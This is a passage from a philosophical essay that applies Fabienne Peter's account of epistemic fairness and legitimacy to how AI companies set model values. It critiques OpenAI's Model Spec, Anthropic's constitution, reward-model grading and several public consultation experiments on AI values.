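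Cristina Lafont disagrees with Peter. She holds that a democracy owes each citizen a justification, and argues that theories which value democracy for finding correct answers imply that citizens should defer once someone has found the answer. She thinks democracy is legitimate because it honours each citizen's equal political authority, so nobody can be required to defer blindly. Peter can reply that deference in her own theory is not wholly blind, because citizens must first be able to identify the authority. But if residents have seen an engineer's qualifications and cannot follow her calculations, they know whom to trust and still lack a reason they can judge for themselves.

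Peter could also require the engineer to explain as much as possible without giving the resident a say in the answer. This would bring her closer to Lafont, but they would still disagree about equal authority. Lafont treats it as a status that citizens keep whatever others know, whereas Peter thinks they have it only on questions to which nobody knows the answer. The family-separation example supports Peter, since it is hard to believe that voters had equal authority to decide whether to take children from their parents. Lafont's view is more attractive when experts propose to reorganise the lives of the people who must defer to them.

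### Too much authority, or too little?

Versari's 2024 conference paper, *Against Political Cognitivism as a Ground of Political*, uses Peter's own objection against her. While Peter treats underdetermination as common but not inevitable, Versari argues that it is inherent in politics, because each discipline that contributes to a decision has its own answer and these answers can hardly be reconciled. If so, nobody ever has cognitive political authority, and only the public will is left.

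The lockdown shows how strong this argument is for complex policies. It is weaker for simple ones, since experts in a single discipline can judge whether a bridge will stand. In the family separation case, the relevant knowledge is moral. It is unclear who the experts are, and the officials who designed the policy disagreed with its critics. Peter has to discount this disagreement, presumably because the policy's supporters lacked justified beliefs or did not respond to objections. That is plausible, but people on both sides of a moral dispute tend to say this about each other. This makes her conditions for authority hard to apply to the example that best supports her case against the public will.

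Mokrosinska disputes the boundary between the two grounds, according to Hollebrandse, whose thesis she supervised. Citizens choose which experts to trust partly by social signs such as reputation, which rest on social consensus, so she concludes that public opinion helps to determine who counts as an authority. Peter can distinguish having authority from getting people to recognise it. If residents trust a fraud with an impressive title, their consensus does not give him an engineer's knowledge. But Peter's identification condition makes some recognition necessary for authority, so an expert whom people have no good way of recognising lacks it, however much she knows.

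Hollebrandse wants cognitive authority to play a larger part, and thinks that Peter's sharp line produces strange results. Suppose nearly all experts recommend policy X, a few recommend Y, and none recommends Z. Because a few dissent, nobody has decisive authority and the public votes. On Peter's theory, a vote for Z would be exactly as legitimate as X would have been if every expert had recommended it. Peter could reply that supporters of Z must still answer the experts before their contributions are valid. Hollebrandse answers that people can meet such norms more or less fully, and concludes that legitimacy comes in degrees. A town's choice between a tennis court and a basketball court needs little legitimacy, but a lockdown needs a high degree of it and should rest on cognitive authority whenever possible. To make this possible more often, citizens would scrutinise experts, and experts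 would check citizens' arguments.

The example does reveal an abrupt shift in Peter's theory, since a little dissent moves a question from the experts to everyone equally. But the remedy has problems too. In Hollebrandse's version, all legitimate decisions bind people fully, so an outvoted citizen gains nothing from learning that a decision is only slightly legitimate. Hollebrandse also suggests that governments should sometimes wait until experts agree, but during a pandemic, waiting is a decision that leads to deaths. And if the experts who check citizens' arguments disagree, someone has to judge between them. Hollebrandse accepts that a community will then have to fall back on the public will.

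Peter's *Publications* page, which runs to 2025, does not list a reply to any of these critics.

### What changed, and how much of epistemic fairness survives

| Situation | Peter in 2007 to 2009 | Peter in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A fair vote on a question nobody can settle | Legitimate | Legitimate |
| A fair vote against what an authority knows should be done | Legitimate | Illegitimate |
| An unfair process that happens to reach the best result | Illegitimate | Illegitimate |
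| A decision by a real authority, without a vote | Illegitimate | Legitimate |

The third row shows that a good outcome does not confer legitimacy. The officials who met in private and spent all the flood money on the port wall chose the plan that saved more lives, but they were lucky, like the flight attendant. The engineers' estimates had favoured dividing the money, so the officials had no good grounds for their choice.

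The official who later read the new study does have some reason to believe that the wall would save more people, though one study is hardly a robust body of evidence. If twenty studies agreed, and saving the most lives were clearly what mattered, she might have cognitive political authority. On Peter's early view, the vote would still have bound her, and she could at most have overridden it. On the later view, her order to build the wall could itself be legitimate, and the villagers would have to accept it. They might well reply that the survival of their villages matters too, and that studies of flood deaths don't make her competent to judge that.

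Epistemic fairness still matters in Peter's later theory, but less than before. The early theory already let people trust a hydrologist about the tides, but her knowledge could only influence the debate, whereas now it can replace it. Criticism still matters because disagreement that persists in good deliberation shows that nobody has decisive authority. Engineers who ignored the woman from the riverside would have missed the evidence about the drains, so they would be poorly placed to claim that authority. But once someone has met the conditions for it, leaving her out of the decision no longer makes the decision illegitimate.

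The norms for debate also cover less than the conditions that Peter took from Longino. Responsiveness resembles Longino's demand for uptake, and standing covers part of her demand for equality. But Peter's norms apply to one contribution at a time, so a group can follow all of them and still leave a shared assumption unexamined. In the barrier case, each engineer might argue well, hold justified beliefs about property losses and respond to every colleague, while nobody asks why the model counts buildings and not people. Their evidence would look unified and their agreement would look like knowledge. Longino's demand that communities cultivate dissent is meant to catch this mistake. Without something like it, a community could treat the engineers as an authority because nobody in the room was likely to disagree.

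## What would epistemic fairness require of those who set AI values?

### How developers set values now

Companies that train AI systems can make the same mistake as the flood engineers. Their staff turn a broad aim, such as fairness on moral questions, into something they can score, and may share assumptions that none of them questions.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each publish a long statement of how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how employees write and revise its statement, the Model Spec. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) expect to revise Anthropic's statement, *Claude's Constitution*, but the blogger thezvi points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that they do not address who must approve the changes.

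A written principle changes a model only through training. Staff show the model example answers and reward it for answers that score well. The scores can come from human raters, another AI model, or a reward model, which is a program that predicts which answers raters would prefer. Carlsmith (2026) says in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* that using a constitution to create and grade this training data is more important than giving it to the model as instructions.

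| Stage | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Any employee can propose changes, dozens have written text, and people from several departments approve it | Named staff write it, with help from outside reviewers and several Claude models |
| Training | Staff use several techniques and do not publish every detail | Staff use the constitution to create examples and grade answers |
| Testing | Staff run a published set of scenarios based on the Model Spec | Staff undertake to report departures from the constitution, for example in the system cards they publish about models |
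| Revising | Public complaints, internal problems, new policies and new products prompt changes | Staff expect important changes but name no one who must approve them |

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that a model asked "Should euthanasia be legal?" should describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives, generally without taking a stance. If someone asks whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal, the model should clearly state that these are wrong. Users, and businesses that build products on the model, can override the neutral default. Anthropic similarly wants Claude to give balanced information on political questions and generally not to offer unsolicited opinions.

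### Is this a political decision?

A company choosing this default may seem more like a newspaper choosing its editorial line than a council imposing a tax. Nobody has to use ChatGPT or believe its answers, and an unhappy user can switch to a competitor. Carlsmith notes that published constitutions help people make that choice, especially if companies take different approaches. Users can also change many of the defaults with a one-sentence instruction. If the public had to settle each rule, one collective decision would replace the choice between competing products, and people who disliked the result would have no alternative.

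Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, rejects this view. He argues that companies that write rules for speech and access at global scale are governing people, whatever the law calls them. He cites the philosopher Seth Lazar, who describes search engines and recommendation systems as "automatic authorities" because they substantially determine what people may know and have, and what options they will get. Lazar argues that those who design and deploy such systems owe the public enough explanation for a reasonable person to judge whether the power over her is legitimate.

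The evidence on how much political influence chatbots have is thin. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. Politics, public policy or social issues came up in about 5.75% of US conversations on Claude's consumer app, but only about one conversation in 10,000 included a request for advice on how to vote. These figures don't measure how the answers affect the people who ask.

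Even a small effect on users' opinions could matter to people who never use a chatbot. Suppose 40 million people vote in a referendum on euthanasia and 10 million of them ask a chatbot about it first. If its framing of the issue moves 1% of those 10 million from No to Yes, 100,000 votes change sides. A No campaign that would have won by 150,000 votes loses by 50,000. The 30 million voters who never consulted the chatbot are bound by the result, and they could not have avoided it by switching to another product.

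Users themselves cannot always leave either, because they may not know what is shaping the model's answers. For example, OpenAI lets a business instruct the model to argue against affirmative action, and acknowledges that users may not know about the instruction.

The private view is convincing when applied to a model's tone, or to a small company whose users have many alternatives. It is much weaker when applied to a widely used system's default on a public question, because the default affects people who cannot opt out. It also gives users little protection from rules they cannot override, unless competitors have different rules.

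Peter's concept of legitimacy still fits this case imperfectly. She asks what makes a decision binding, but an AI's answer about euthanasia does not oblige anyone to do anything. Applbaum's account fits better because it separates legitimate power from any duty to obey. The question is then what entitles a company to exercise this power over people who disagree with how it does so.

Unlike Peter, Abiri follows Weber in treating legitimacy as a matter of whether people accept power as rightful. He could therefore count a company's power as legitimate if the public were content, even if the company had excluded its critics. But he makes a point that Peter's account needs. Meta, which owns Facebook, set up an Oversight Board that reviews decisions about users' posts and publishes its reasons. Abiri thinks such a board can legitimate how a company moderates speech without explaining why the company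 should have that power. Peter also held that a political body must be entitled to make its decision. A company could therefore meet every condition of epistemic fairness and still lack the authority to decide for everyone.

Anthropic's constitution gives Claude questions to ask about anyone who seeks power: did they gain it by methods widely recognised as fair, is it subject to meaningful checks, and do they act openly? Building better products counts as a fair method, courts and the press are real checks on Anthropic, and the constitution is public. But these questions allow a company to be legitimate without giving the people its choices affect any part in making them, which Peter's conditions rule out.

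### Before anyone drafts a principle

Peter's 2008 paper does not discuss AI, so what follows extends her conditions to it. She wanted those conditions to apply well before a vote, which for a company means before the first draft of its AI's values.

Staff who ask how their model can stay neutral about euthanasia have already assumed that it should be neutral, and that euthanasia is a matter of reasonable disagreement, like taxes, rather than a settled question, like slavery. A disabled campaigner may object that whether lives like hers are worth living is not a question with two respectable sides. A dying man in a country that bans euthanasia may object that a model with no opinion helps to keep the ban in place. OpenAI accepts a similar point about models that refuse to discuss a topic, since it treats refusal as an implicit endorsement of the status quo, but it does not apply the point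 to models that discuss a topic and remain neutral.

A fair forum would let both of them challenge the question while the company could still change it. At present outsiders can send OpenAI comments, but employees decide which ones to act on. Political fairness would give outsiders some power over the agenda. For example, the company might have to consider, and publish a response to, any question that enough people or affected groups raised.

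The next step is to find out how the principle affects people, and the choice of measure matters as much here as it did at the two inlets. Suppose the company tests 1,000 answers about euthanasia and reviewers judge 980 of them balanced, a score of 98%. The other 20 all went to people who had mentioned that they were seriously ill, and failed to tell them about care that might relieve their suffering. Only 50 of the 1,000 answers went to such people, so the failure rate for those with the most at stake was 40%.

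The staff would probably look for this pattern only if someone suggested it, and a hospice nurse is more likely to suggest it than an engineer. Uptake would require the company to add the measure or explain why it is a bad one. Under tempered equality, a doctor's word would carry extra weight on how well a drug controls pain, but not on whether a life in pain is worth continuing.

Critics also need evidence, and the companies hold nearly all of it. Outsiders cannot read other people's private conversations, for good reason. A company could instead let them propose analyses, run these itself and publish the totals, as Anthropic did with its own questions about the election. These analyses would still miss people who do not use the product, including some disabled people and doctors, so researchers would have to reach them separately.

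### Drafting, and what training does to the draft

OpenAI accepts that there is often no one morally correct answer that everyone can agree on, and that intelligence alone does not settle which trade-offs to make. That is a good reason to want a fair procedure. Yet the people who approve the final text work for the company. OpenAI reports that they often reach real consensus once they write the trade-offs down precisely. This is encouraging, but Longino would expect people who share an employer to share some assumptions.

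At the drafting stage, the most important public standard is the one that separates contested questions from settled ones. OpenAI treats fundamental human rights violations as settled wrongs. This works for genocide but is little help with euthanasia, because opponents appeal to a right to life and supporters to a right to decide about one's own body. A company could instead count a question as contested when surveys show deep disagreement, but then slavery would once have qualified. Whichever test it uses, the public needs to know it to object. According to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Anthropic's more specific guidelines have a similar gap, because it is unclear what sources they draw on or how they rank against one another.

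Askell and colleagues hope for value judgements that "wide swaths of relevant stakeholders can feel reasonably comfortable with". This resembles Biale and Liveriero's idea of a robust decision, except that Askell and colleagues estimate what others would accept. Peter would want the stakeholders to take part in the deliberation, and to vote if they still disagreed.

Even a fair draft would leave much undecided, because applying "without taking a stance" requires thousands of judgements about particular answers. One answer might start with a patient's wish to control her own death, and another with the danger that relatives will pressure her. Even if both mention every argument, they may leave readers with different impressions. Whoever decides which one scores higher is setting the model's values, perhaps without realising it.

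Suppose ten raters review an answer. Seven call it balanced, and the three who object are the only disabled people in the group. If the company averages the scores, it records the answer as 70% acceptable. The reward model is then trained to favour similar answers, using data that omits who objected and why. The three raters had an equal vote, so the process met the simplest standard of political fairness. Epistemic fairness would also require the company to ask them for their reasons and let them criticise the grading instructions as well as the answer. If they were mistaken, the company could keep its score and explain why.

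Replacing the raters with an AI model makes grading cheaper and more consistent but does not remove the problem. If the model learned from the company's earlier judgements, it will tend to reproduce the assumptions behind them, so agreement among ten such models would be weak evidence that an answer was fair.

Outsiders usually cannot inspect this stage. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that many leading reward models are not public, and warns that the choices behind them will remain closed to scrutiny without transparency and public involvement. Peter's objection to Kitcher applies here. If the public chose the principles and experts did the training in private, the public could not check the assumptions used to turn "balanced" into a score.

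### Testing and revising

OpenAI's tests check whether a model behaves as the Model Spec intends. A model that never takes a side on euthanasia could pass them all, even though the campaigner's complaint was that it ought to take a side. The agency could likewise have shown that its barrier reduced property losses. Fair testing would also need tests that critics help write and that could count against the principle itself. OpenAI has made this easier by publishing its scenarios, because critics can at least see which cases it left out.

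The companies come closest to meeting Longino's demand for uptake when they make revisions. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) credit several changes of September 2025 to public input. The company also keeps a public list of its changes, but such a list omits the objections that led nowhere. The campaigner would need to see a reply next to her objection, and she would have to answer that reply if she wanted to press the matter. Someone would also have to be responsible for reopening the question, so it matters that Anthropic's writers have not named anyone.

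Real companies will fall short of all this. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) doubts that complete procedural legitimacy is possible in real institutions, because some people always have more power, expertise and information than others. Tempered equality allows for differences in expertise. Differences in power and information are a more serious problem, because a company that pays the staff, owns the data and can end the discussion has an advantage over the other participants. An outside body with control over part of the process would reduce that advantage, though people would then argue over who should sit on it.

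### Who belongs to the constituency?

Peter starts from a democratic constituency whose members already share institutions, but a chatbot's users do not form such a constituency. Anthropic says in its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) that it asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. Those countries have different laws on euthanasia, and the users have no common parliament. Abiri thinks claims to rightful authority over model behaviour stay fragile without a link to an identifiable political community.

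One answer is to count everyone equally, wherever they live. Suppose users must choose whether the model stays neutral on euthanasia or says that it is wrong. In country A, 60% of the 200 million users want neutrality, while in country B, 80% of the 50 million users want the model to say that euthanasia is wrong. Neutrality wins by 130 million to 120 million, and B's large majority loses on a question that its citizens would normally settle for themselves.

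Since answers given in country B have little effect on people in country A, the company could use a different default in each country. That would not work for a rule against helping people make biological weapons, because a weapon made in B could kill people in A. A reasonable principle is that the constituency for a rule should include everyone the rule seriously affects. Some rules would then need a worldwide constituency and others a national one, while each user could choose a model's tone. People would still dispute which effects are serious, and nobody has yet built a fair forum for the whole world.

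Letting each country decide also raises the question of who speaks for it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* recommends drawing on law, partly because democratic publics can indirectly determine which values govern them and write those values into law. This would give companies a more legitimate source of values than their own staff. But a government that censors its critics cannot claim that its laws came from fair deliberation. OpenAI wants its models to explain the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, a subject that China's government heavily censors. On Peter's early view, the government has no better claim than OpenAI to decide what the models say about it. OpenAI's policy serves the people of China better than censorship does, since they need such information to deliberate at all. That is a reason to think the policy good, but it does not make the policy legitimate.

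National borders also divide the people with most at stake. Disabled people in A and B may have more in common with one another than with the majority in their own country, and they may be too few in either country to be heard. A forum that invited people only as national representatives would leave them out.

### Secrets and deadlines

Companies have reasons to keep parts of their work private. Competitors could copy a reward model, and a precise account of what a model will refuse could help someone get around the refusal. Peter's conditions require that critics can reach the evidence, assumptions and standards that support a decision, which companies can allow without publishing everything. For questions about euthanasia, the company could publish its grading instructions, a sample of graded answers and the reasons for disputed scores, while keeping the reward model itself secret. It is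 hard to see how anyone could misuse this material.

Rules about weapons or cyberattacks are the hard cases because their details are dangerous. Independent reviewers could examine them in confidence, as judges sometimes hear secret evidence. This privilege is justified if the public can see how the reviewers were chosen and hear their conclusions. Secrecy about which models a statement covers is harder to defend. Anthropic's constitution covers only its mainline models, and Carlsmith himself thinks an ideal constitution would also cover models a company uses internally.

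Even a company that hides nothing can change its models too quickly for the public to deliberate about them. OpenAI's release notes list Model Spec revisions in September, October and December 2025 and August 2026. Between the last two, the company introduced GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT, and made an existing model's default personality more conversational. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead. A year-long public inquiry would end up examining models that OpenAI had already replaced.

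But the question about euthanasia does not change with each model. A company could let the public deliberate slowly about lasting principles while still releasing models that follow the current version. When something new came up, such as a model that can act on a patient's behalf, staff could set a temporary rule that would expire unless a fair process renewed it. Without the expiry date, a company that liked its temporary rule would have no reason to complete that process quickly.

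AI rules are also easier to undo than flood barriers. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because its monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. But such monitoring catches only the faults it has been set up to detect. It would miss a slightly slanted answer about euthanasia, and a referendum could be over before the campaigner persuaded the company to investigate.

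## Do existing public consultations on AI values meet these conditions?

AI companies and researchers have begun to ask the public how AI systems should behave. None of their main exercises meets all of Peter's conditions, mostly because the organisers question participants separately and combine their answers without letting participants deliberate.

Organisers have a practical reason to skip deliberation. The political scientist James Fishkin describes a trilemma in which it is hard to have participation, equality and good discussion all at once. A thousand people can each vote on forty statements online in an evening, but they can't all question the same expert.

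### Writing rules by vote

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tried to train a model on principles from the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how they recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements.

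The researchers shaped the list too. They wrote 21 statements to start the process, seven of them based on the constitution Anthropic already used. They also removed duplicates, nonsense and abuse, which left 275 statements. Most of the removals were routine, but the researchers also cut "The AI should report illegal activity" because their model could not report anything. An AI agent with an email account can, and whether it should is now a serious question about AI values. The participant who proposed the rule had nowhere to argue for keeping it.

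The researchers then chose the statements with the highest "group-aware consensus". Software sorted the voters into two groups by how they voted, and each statement's score was roughly the share who agreed in one group multiplied by the share who agreed in the other. A statement that 90% of one group and 80% of the other accepted would score 0.72 and just miss the cut-off of 0.723. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the process is still a kind of majority rule. A dissenting group can block a statement only if it is large enough for the software to separate it from the rest. If disabled people made up 5% of each group and all of them rejected a statement that everyone else accepted, the statement would still score 0.90 (0.95 × 0.95) and go into the constitution.

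The cut-off also excludes disputed questions. Any statement that took a side on euthanasia would probably fall below it, so the public would decide only questions on which it already agreed. Huang and colleagues take the low polarisation as a sign that public input could bridge partisan divides. But it is easy to agree that an AI should be respectful, and they acknowledge that people who share a principle may disagree about how to apply it.

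They trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. The two constitutions overlapped by about half, and the public one put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the two models scored almost the same on language and mathematics. The public model matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well across the political spectrum, probably because it declined more often to give an opinion. That need not be a failure, since people may want an assistant that doesn't share their politics.

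Anthropic's 2024 model card for Claude 3 credits this research with one new principle, on respect for disability rights. But the public did not write the constitution that followed in 2026, and a commentator on the website Lawfare wonders whether outsiders who examine it will have any real authority to amend it.

### Ranking answers

Anthropic's participants proposed rules without seeing how a model would apply them, whereas in 2025 OpenAI asked people to judge answers without reading the rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English, reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts each. They ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their choices. Staff selected the prompts, and AI models wrote the answers.

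OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time and disagreed mostly about political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. This figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Model Spec. OpenAI had trained that model on human preference data, so its rankings may have matched participants' views on points where the text did not.

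Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and internal reviewers decided which to adopt. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified its rules on political content but did not adopt proposals to allow tailored political content or erotica for adults. The reviewers considered risks such as mass manipulation. Participants judged one answer at a time, so they had little reason to think about such risks. On Peter's account, OpenAI should have explained the risks to the participants and let them respond. OpenAI admits that it did not check its final proposals with them, and that a largely automated process may not provide enough legitimacy.

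A single survey may also record passing reactions. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update*, teams the company had funded to test ways of gathering public input found that opinion changed frequently, even from day to day. However, people who deliberate may change their minds as well.

A follow-up study, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), published about 15,000 criteria that participants had used to judge answers to 986 prompts. In one prompt, a manager asks how to avoid hiring women without getting sued. Some participants wanted the model to state a clear moral objection, and others wanted a neutral tone. The criteria therefore record reasons that an average score would hide, like those of the three disabled raters who object to an answer about euthanasia.

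Participants never saw the criteria that others had written. The full version of the scoring formula multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If a hospice nurse wrote a criterion and was the only person to rate it, giving it a 10, it would count as much as one that sixteen people rated 5 on average (5 × 2). That gives her considerable weight, but no chance to persuade the others. Hitzig and colleagues also published a shorter version with at most four compatible criteria per prompt, which they say often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives.

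### Using AI to find common ground

Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", named after Jürgen Habermas, comes closer to deliberation. Each participant writes an opinion on a social or political question. One language model drafts statements that the group might share, and another predicts how strongly each member would endorse them. The system picks a statement, the participants criticise it, and the system revises it. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people, who preferred its statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased.

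The criticisms did affect the text. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a later essay by members of the team, participants approved of the revised statements more than the first ones, and groups ended up less divided. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones gave minorities extra weight. Longino could welcome this if the minority's criticisms were good, though someone who only counts opinions would call it a bias. Approval ratings don't measure whether the criticisms were good.

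Participants address their criticisms to the system instead of to one another, and it gives them no evidence to challenge. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the system's purpose is to find common ground among people who are already informed. A group divided over euthanasia might all endorse a statement that dying patients deserve compassion and proper safeguards without resolving their disagreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews similar criticisms, including Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with Habermas's own theory, in which deliberation does not have to aim at consensus. Peter also rejects consensus as the aim.

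### Sending an AI to argue for you

People still have to read, write and come back when an AI mediates, so their attention limits how much they can take part, as *Habermolt* (2026) points out. An AI agent could instead deliberate on each person's behalf. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. They asked 746 Americans to divide a budget between four AI safety priorities, which the researchers had chosen, in three different ways:

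- The participant argued directly with four AI agents that played other people, and on average rated this 7.6 out of 10 for satisfaction.
- An agent interviewed the participant and then argued for them, which they rated 6.9.
- A single model interviewed the participant and wrote the policy alone, which they rated 6.1.

Participants thought the first two processes about equally fair, although one felt that "my agent was steamrolled". That complaint is plausible, because in 5,947 further discussions with simulated people, agents moved the final budget closer to their person's wishes when they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated their preferences in numbers or spoke later. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude had the most influence, and those running on Mistral's model had the least. Telling agents to argue logically or use personal stories made no significant difference. Under tempered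 equality, a person's influence could depend on relevant knowledge, but not on how stubborn her agent is or which company made its model.

In an earlier trial, the agents wrote policies in ordinary prose and agreed at the first opportunity. Lasting disagreement appeared only when the researchers made them divide a fixed budget. Simulated people are weak evidence about real ones, but the result suggests Anthropic's participants may also have agreed partly because their principles were general and required no trade-offs.

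### Forty people and three weekends

The clearest recent example of deliberation about AI among people is an assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, though it dealt with the county government's use of AI and not with the values of a model. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, 40 randomly selected residents met over three weekends to discuss topics including bias, accuracy and the environmental effects of data centres. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. They spent more than 1,000 hours on the task in total, or over 25 hours each on average, whereas participants in Anthropic's consultation cast about 38 votes each.

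| Exercise | Equal chance to take part | Forum for criticism | Uptake | Public standards | Tempered equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Partly: a US sample of people familiar with generative AI | No: people could add statements but not discuss them | Partly: it changed an experimental model and added one principle to Claude's constitution | Partly: the researchers published the data and the cut-off, but participants could not contest them | No: researchers removed, merged and reworded statements |
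| OpenAI's surveys | Partly: 19 countries, but only people who read English | No: participants judged answers alone | Partly: OpenAI changed some rules but did not check them with participants | Partly: the Model Spec and the criteria are public, but staff made the final judgement | No: staff chose the prompts and decided on the changes |
| Habermas Machine | Partly: volunteers in an experiment | Partly: people could criticise the draft but not the question | Yes for the group's statement, but it set no AI's values | No: the system aims at endorsement, and participants could not change that aim | Partly: everyone could criticise, but the designers decided how to combine opinions |
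| AI representatives | Partly: a US sample | Partly: people or their agents could argue, but only with AI agents | No: the budgets were hypothetical | No: the researchers fixed the priorities | No: wordy and uncooperative agents gained influence |
| Snohomish County assembly | Yes, within the county | Yes: residents discussed the issues together | Partly: residents could shape the recommendations, but these did not bind the county | Unclear | Partly: residents approved the text, but organisers ran the process |

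### Better scores and satisfied participants

The lower bias scores in Anthropic's experiment are the clearest measured effect of public input on a model, and an instrumentalist would count them in favour of consulting people. But they can't show that the rules were legitimate. If Anthropic's staff had written the public's constitution themselves, word for word, and trained a model on it in the same way, the scores would have been the same, because the test doesn't measure who had a say in the rules.

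The scores also do not show whether the model followed those rules. Huang and colleagues did not measure this directly, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet investigated how far a model trained in this way follows a specific principle. Hitzig and colleagues compared models with the participants' criteria more directly. OpenAI's GPT-5 models generally met two of the four main criteria for each prompt. When new participants compared two answers, they preferred the one with the higher score a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. But this only shows that the criteria partly capture what people like.

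Fairness ratings come closer to measuring legitimacy, but in Weber's sense, because they show whether people accept a process. They are also some evidence of legitimacy in Peter's sense, because a participant who felt ignored may have noticed a real fault. But people can rate only what they see, and Anthropic's participants might have been satisfied without knowing which statements the researchers had removed. A list of objections with the sponsor's replies would be better evidence, especially if it included cases where the sponsor gave up something it wanted to keep.

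### Whose purposes do consultations serve?

The Snohomish assembly is a mini-public, a small and roughly representative group of citizens convened to discuss an issue. Marit Böker, a political theorist, argues in *Justification, Critique and Deliberative Legitimacy* that mini-publics can serve the authorities that convene them. In her view, deliberation makes power legitimate only if citizens can demand, and keep demanding, a justification from those who hold it. But in most mini-publics, the authorities choose the issue, the timing and the experts, and decide what to do with the result. They can use the event to collect information, calm a dispute or find out how best to win support for a policy.

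Böker's example is a Danish citizens' jury on genetically modified organisms. Participants felt that the agenda limited which views they could discuss, that the choice of experts was biased and that they had too little time. Some believed that others had misinterpreted their final document, and some said that with fuller information they would have voted differently.

Her argument applies even more strongly to surveys by AI companies. The company writes the questions, interprets the answers and decides what to change, and can then cite the public's involvement in its favour. Huang and colleagues are careful not to claim to speak for the US public as a whole. But even a careful company chooses when to consult, and the people affected have no power to start a consultation themselves.

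Defenders of mini-publics can reply that a representative group of citizens would rarely meet without an organiser, and that ordinary public debate favours people with time, money and confidence. Organisers can provide balanced information, access to experts and a facilitator who stops a few people from dominating. Sponsors do not always get what they want. At a French conference on genetically modified food, the citizens were more critical than the sponsors had expected, even though the steering committee interfered more than usual.

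Böker answers that the French citizens were critical in spite of the design. She thinks critical attitudes come from a society's political culture and that organisers can't engineer them. She still sees a use for mini-publics, for example in drawing marginalised people into public debate. She is right that no design can guarantee criticism, but some can easily prevent it. The Danish jurors already had critical attitudes but lacked time, information and control over the agenda. Peter's conditions concern these opportunities. Böker herself suggests giving participants more power over the organisers, and perhaps letting citizens start mini-publics and set their agendas.

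Independent funding and organisation would also help. Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, call in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. They are writing about the speed of AI development, and argue that evaluators who are hired by the companies and judge by the companies' own risk thresholds cannot reassure rivals. A company's own consultation on values has much the same weakness. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign is working for community assemblies and global citizen deliberation, but no assembly yet has authority over what a widely used model does.

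Even an independent assembly would leave nearly everyone out. In an abstract on the blog Equality by Lot, the philosopher Dominique Leydet distinguishes an equal chance of selection from an equal opportunity to take part. A lottery gives the disabled campaigner the same tiny chance as everyone else, but if she isn't selected, she has no opportunity to object to a neutral answer on euthanasia. The assembly could give her that opportunity by accepting objections from anybody and replying to them in public. The company could agree in advance to adopt the assembly's recommendations or publish its reasons for refusing, and to let the assembly respond before the next version of the rules takes effect.

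## Could AI developers or their systems know enough to decide alone?

An assembly on AI values could meet all of Peter's conditions and still choose worse rules than the company's staff, a panel of ethicists or the model itself would. Someone who cares about results will ask why the public should decide if one of the others would choose better rules.

### If the model really were better

Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, make a good case for AI judgement, then argue that current training methods do not produce it. People overlook relevant facts and treat similar cases differently, so whether a patient gets a new kidney can depend largely on who decides. An AI system can apply one detailed procedure to millions of cases. If it can also distribute unavoidable risks better than people do, for example when a self-driving car is about to crash,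 not using it would be hard to justify.

Suppose a model advises hospices on 10,000 difficult cases a year. It gives bad advice in 300 of them under rules its developer wrote alone, and in 800 under rules from a well-run citizens' assembly. Suppose too that everyone agrees in hindsight about which advice was bad. Then 500 more patients get bad advice each year under the assembly's rules.

On Peter's early view, the developer's rules still lack legitimacy. Their record, like the accurate coin's, only gives the assembly an excellent reason to adopt them, so the developer should publish the figures and argue its case. On her 2023 view, being right isn't enough either. But if the developer or its model has cognitive political authority, meaning an epistemic advantage strong enough to permit a binding decision, its choice is legitimate and the assembly should defer.

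If the advantage belongs to the model, the developer has to defer to the model as well, even when the developer may not like the answer. A company that accepted its model's judgement about dying patients but overruled it whenever the answer would reduce sales would be relying on an authority it did not respect.

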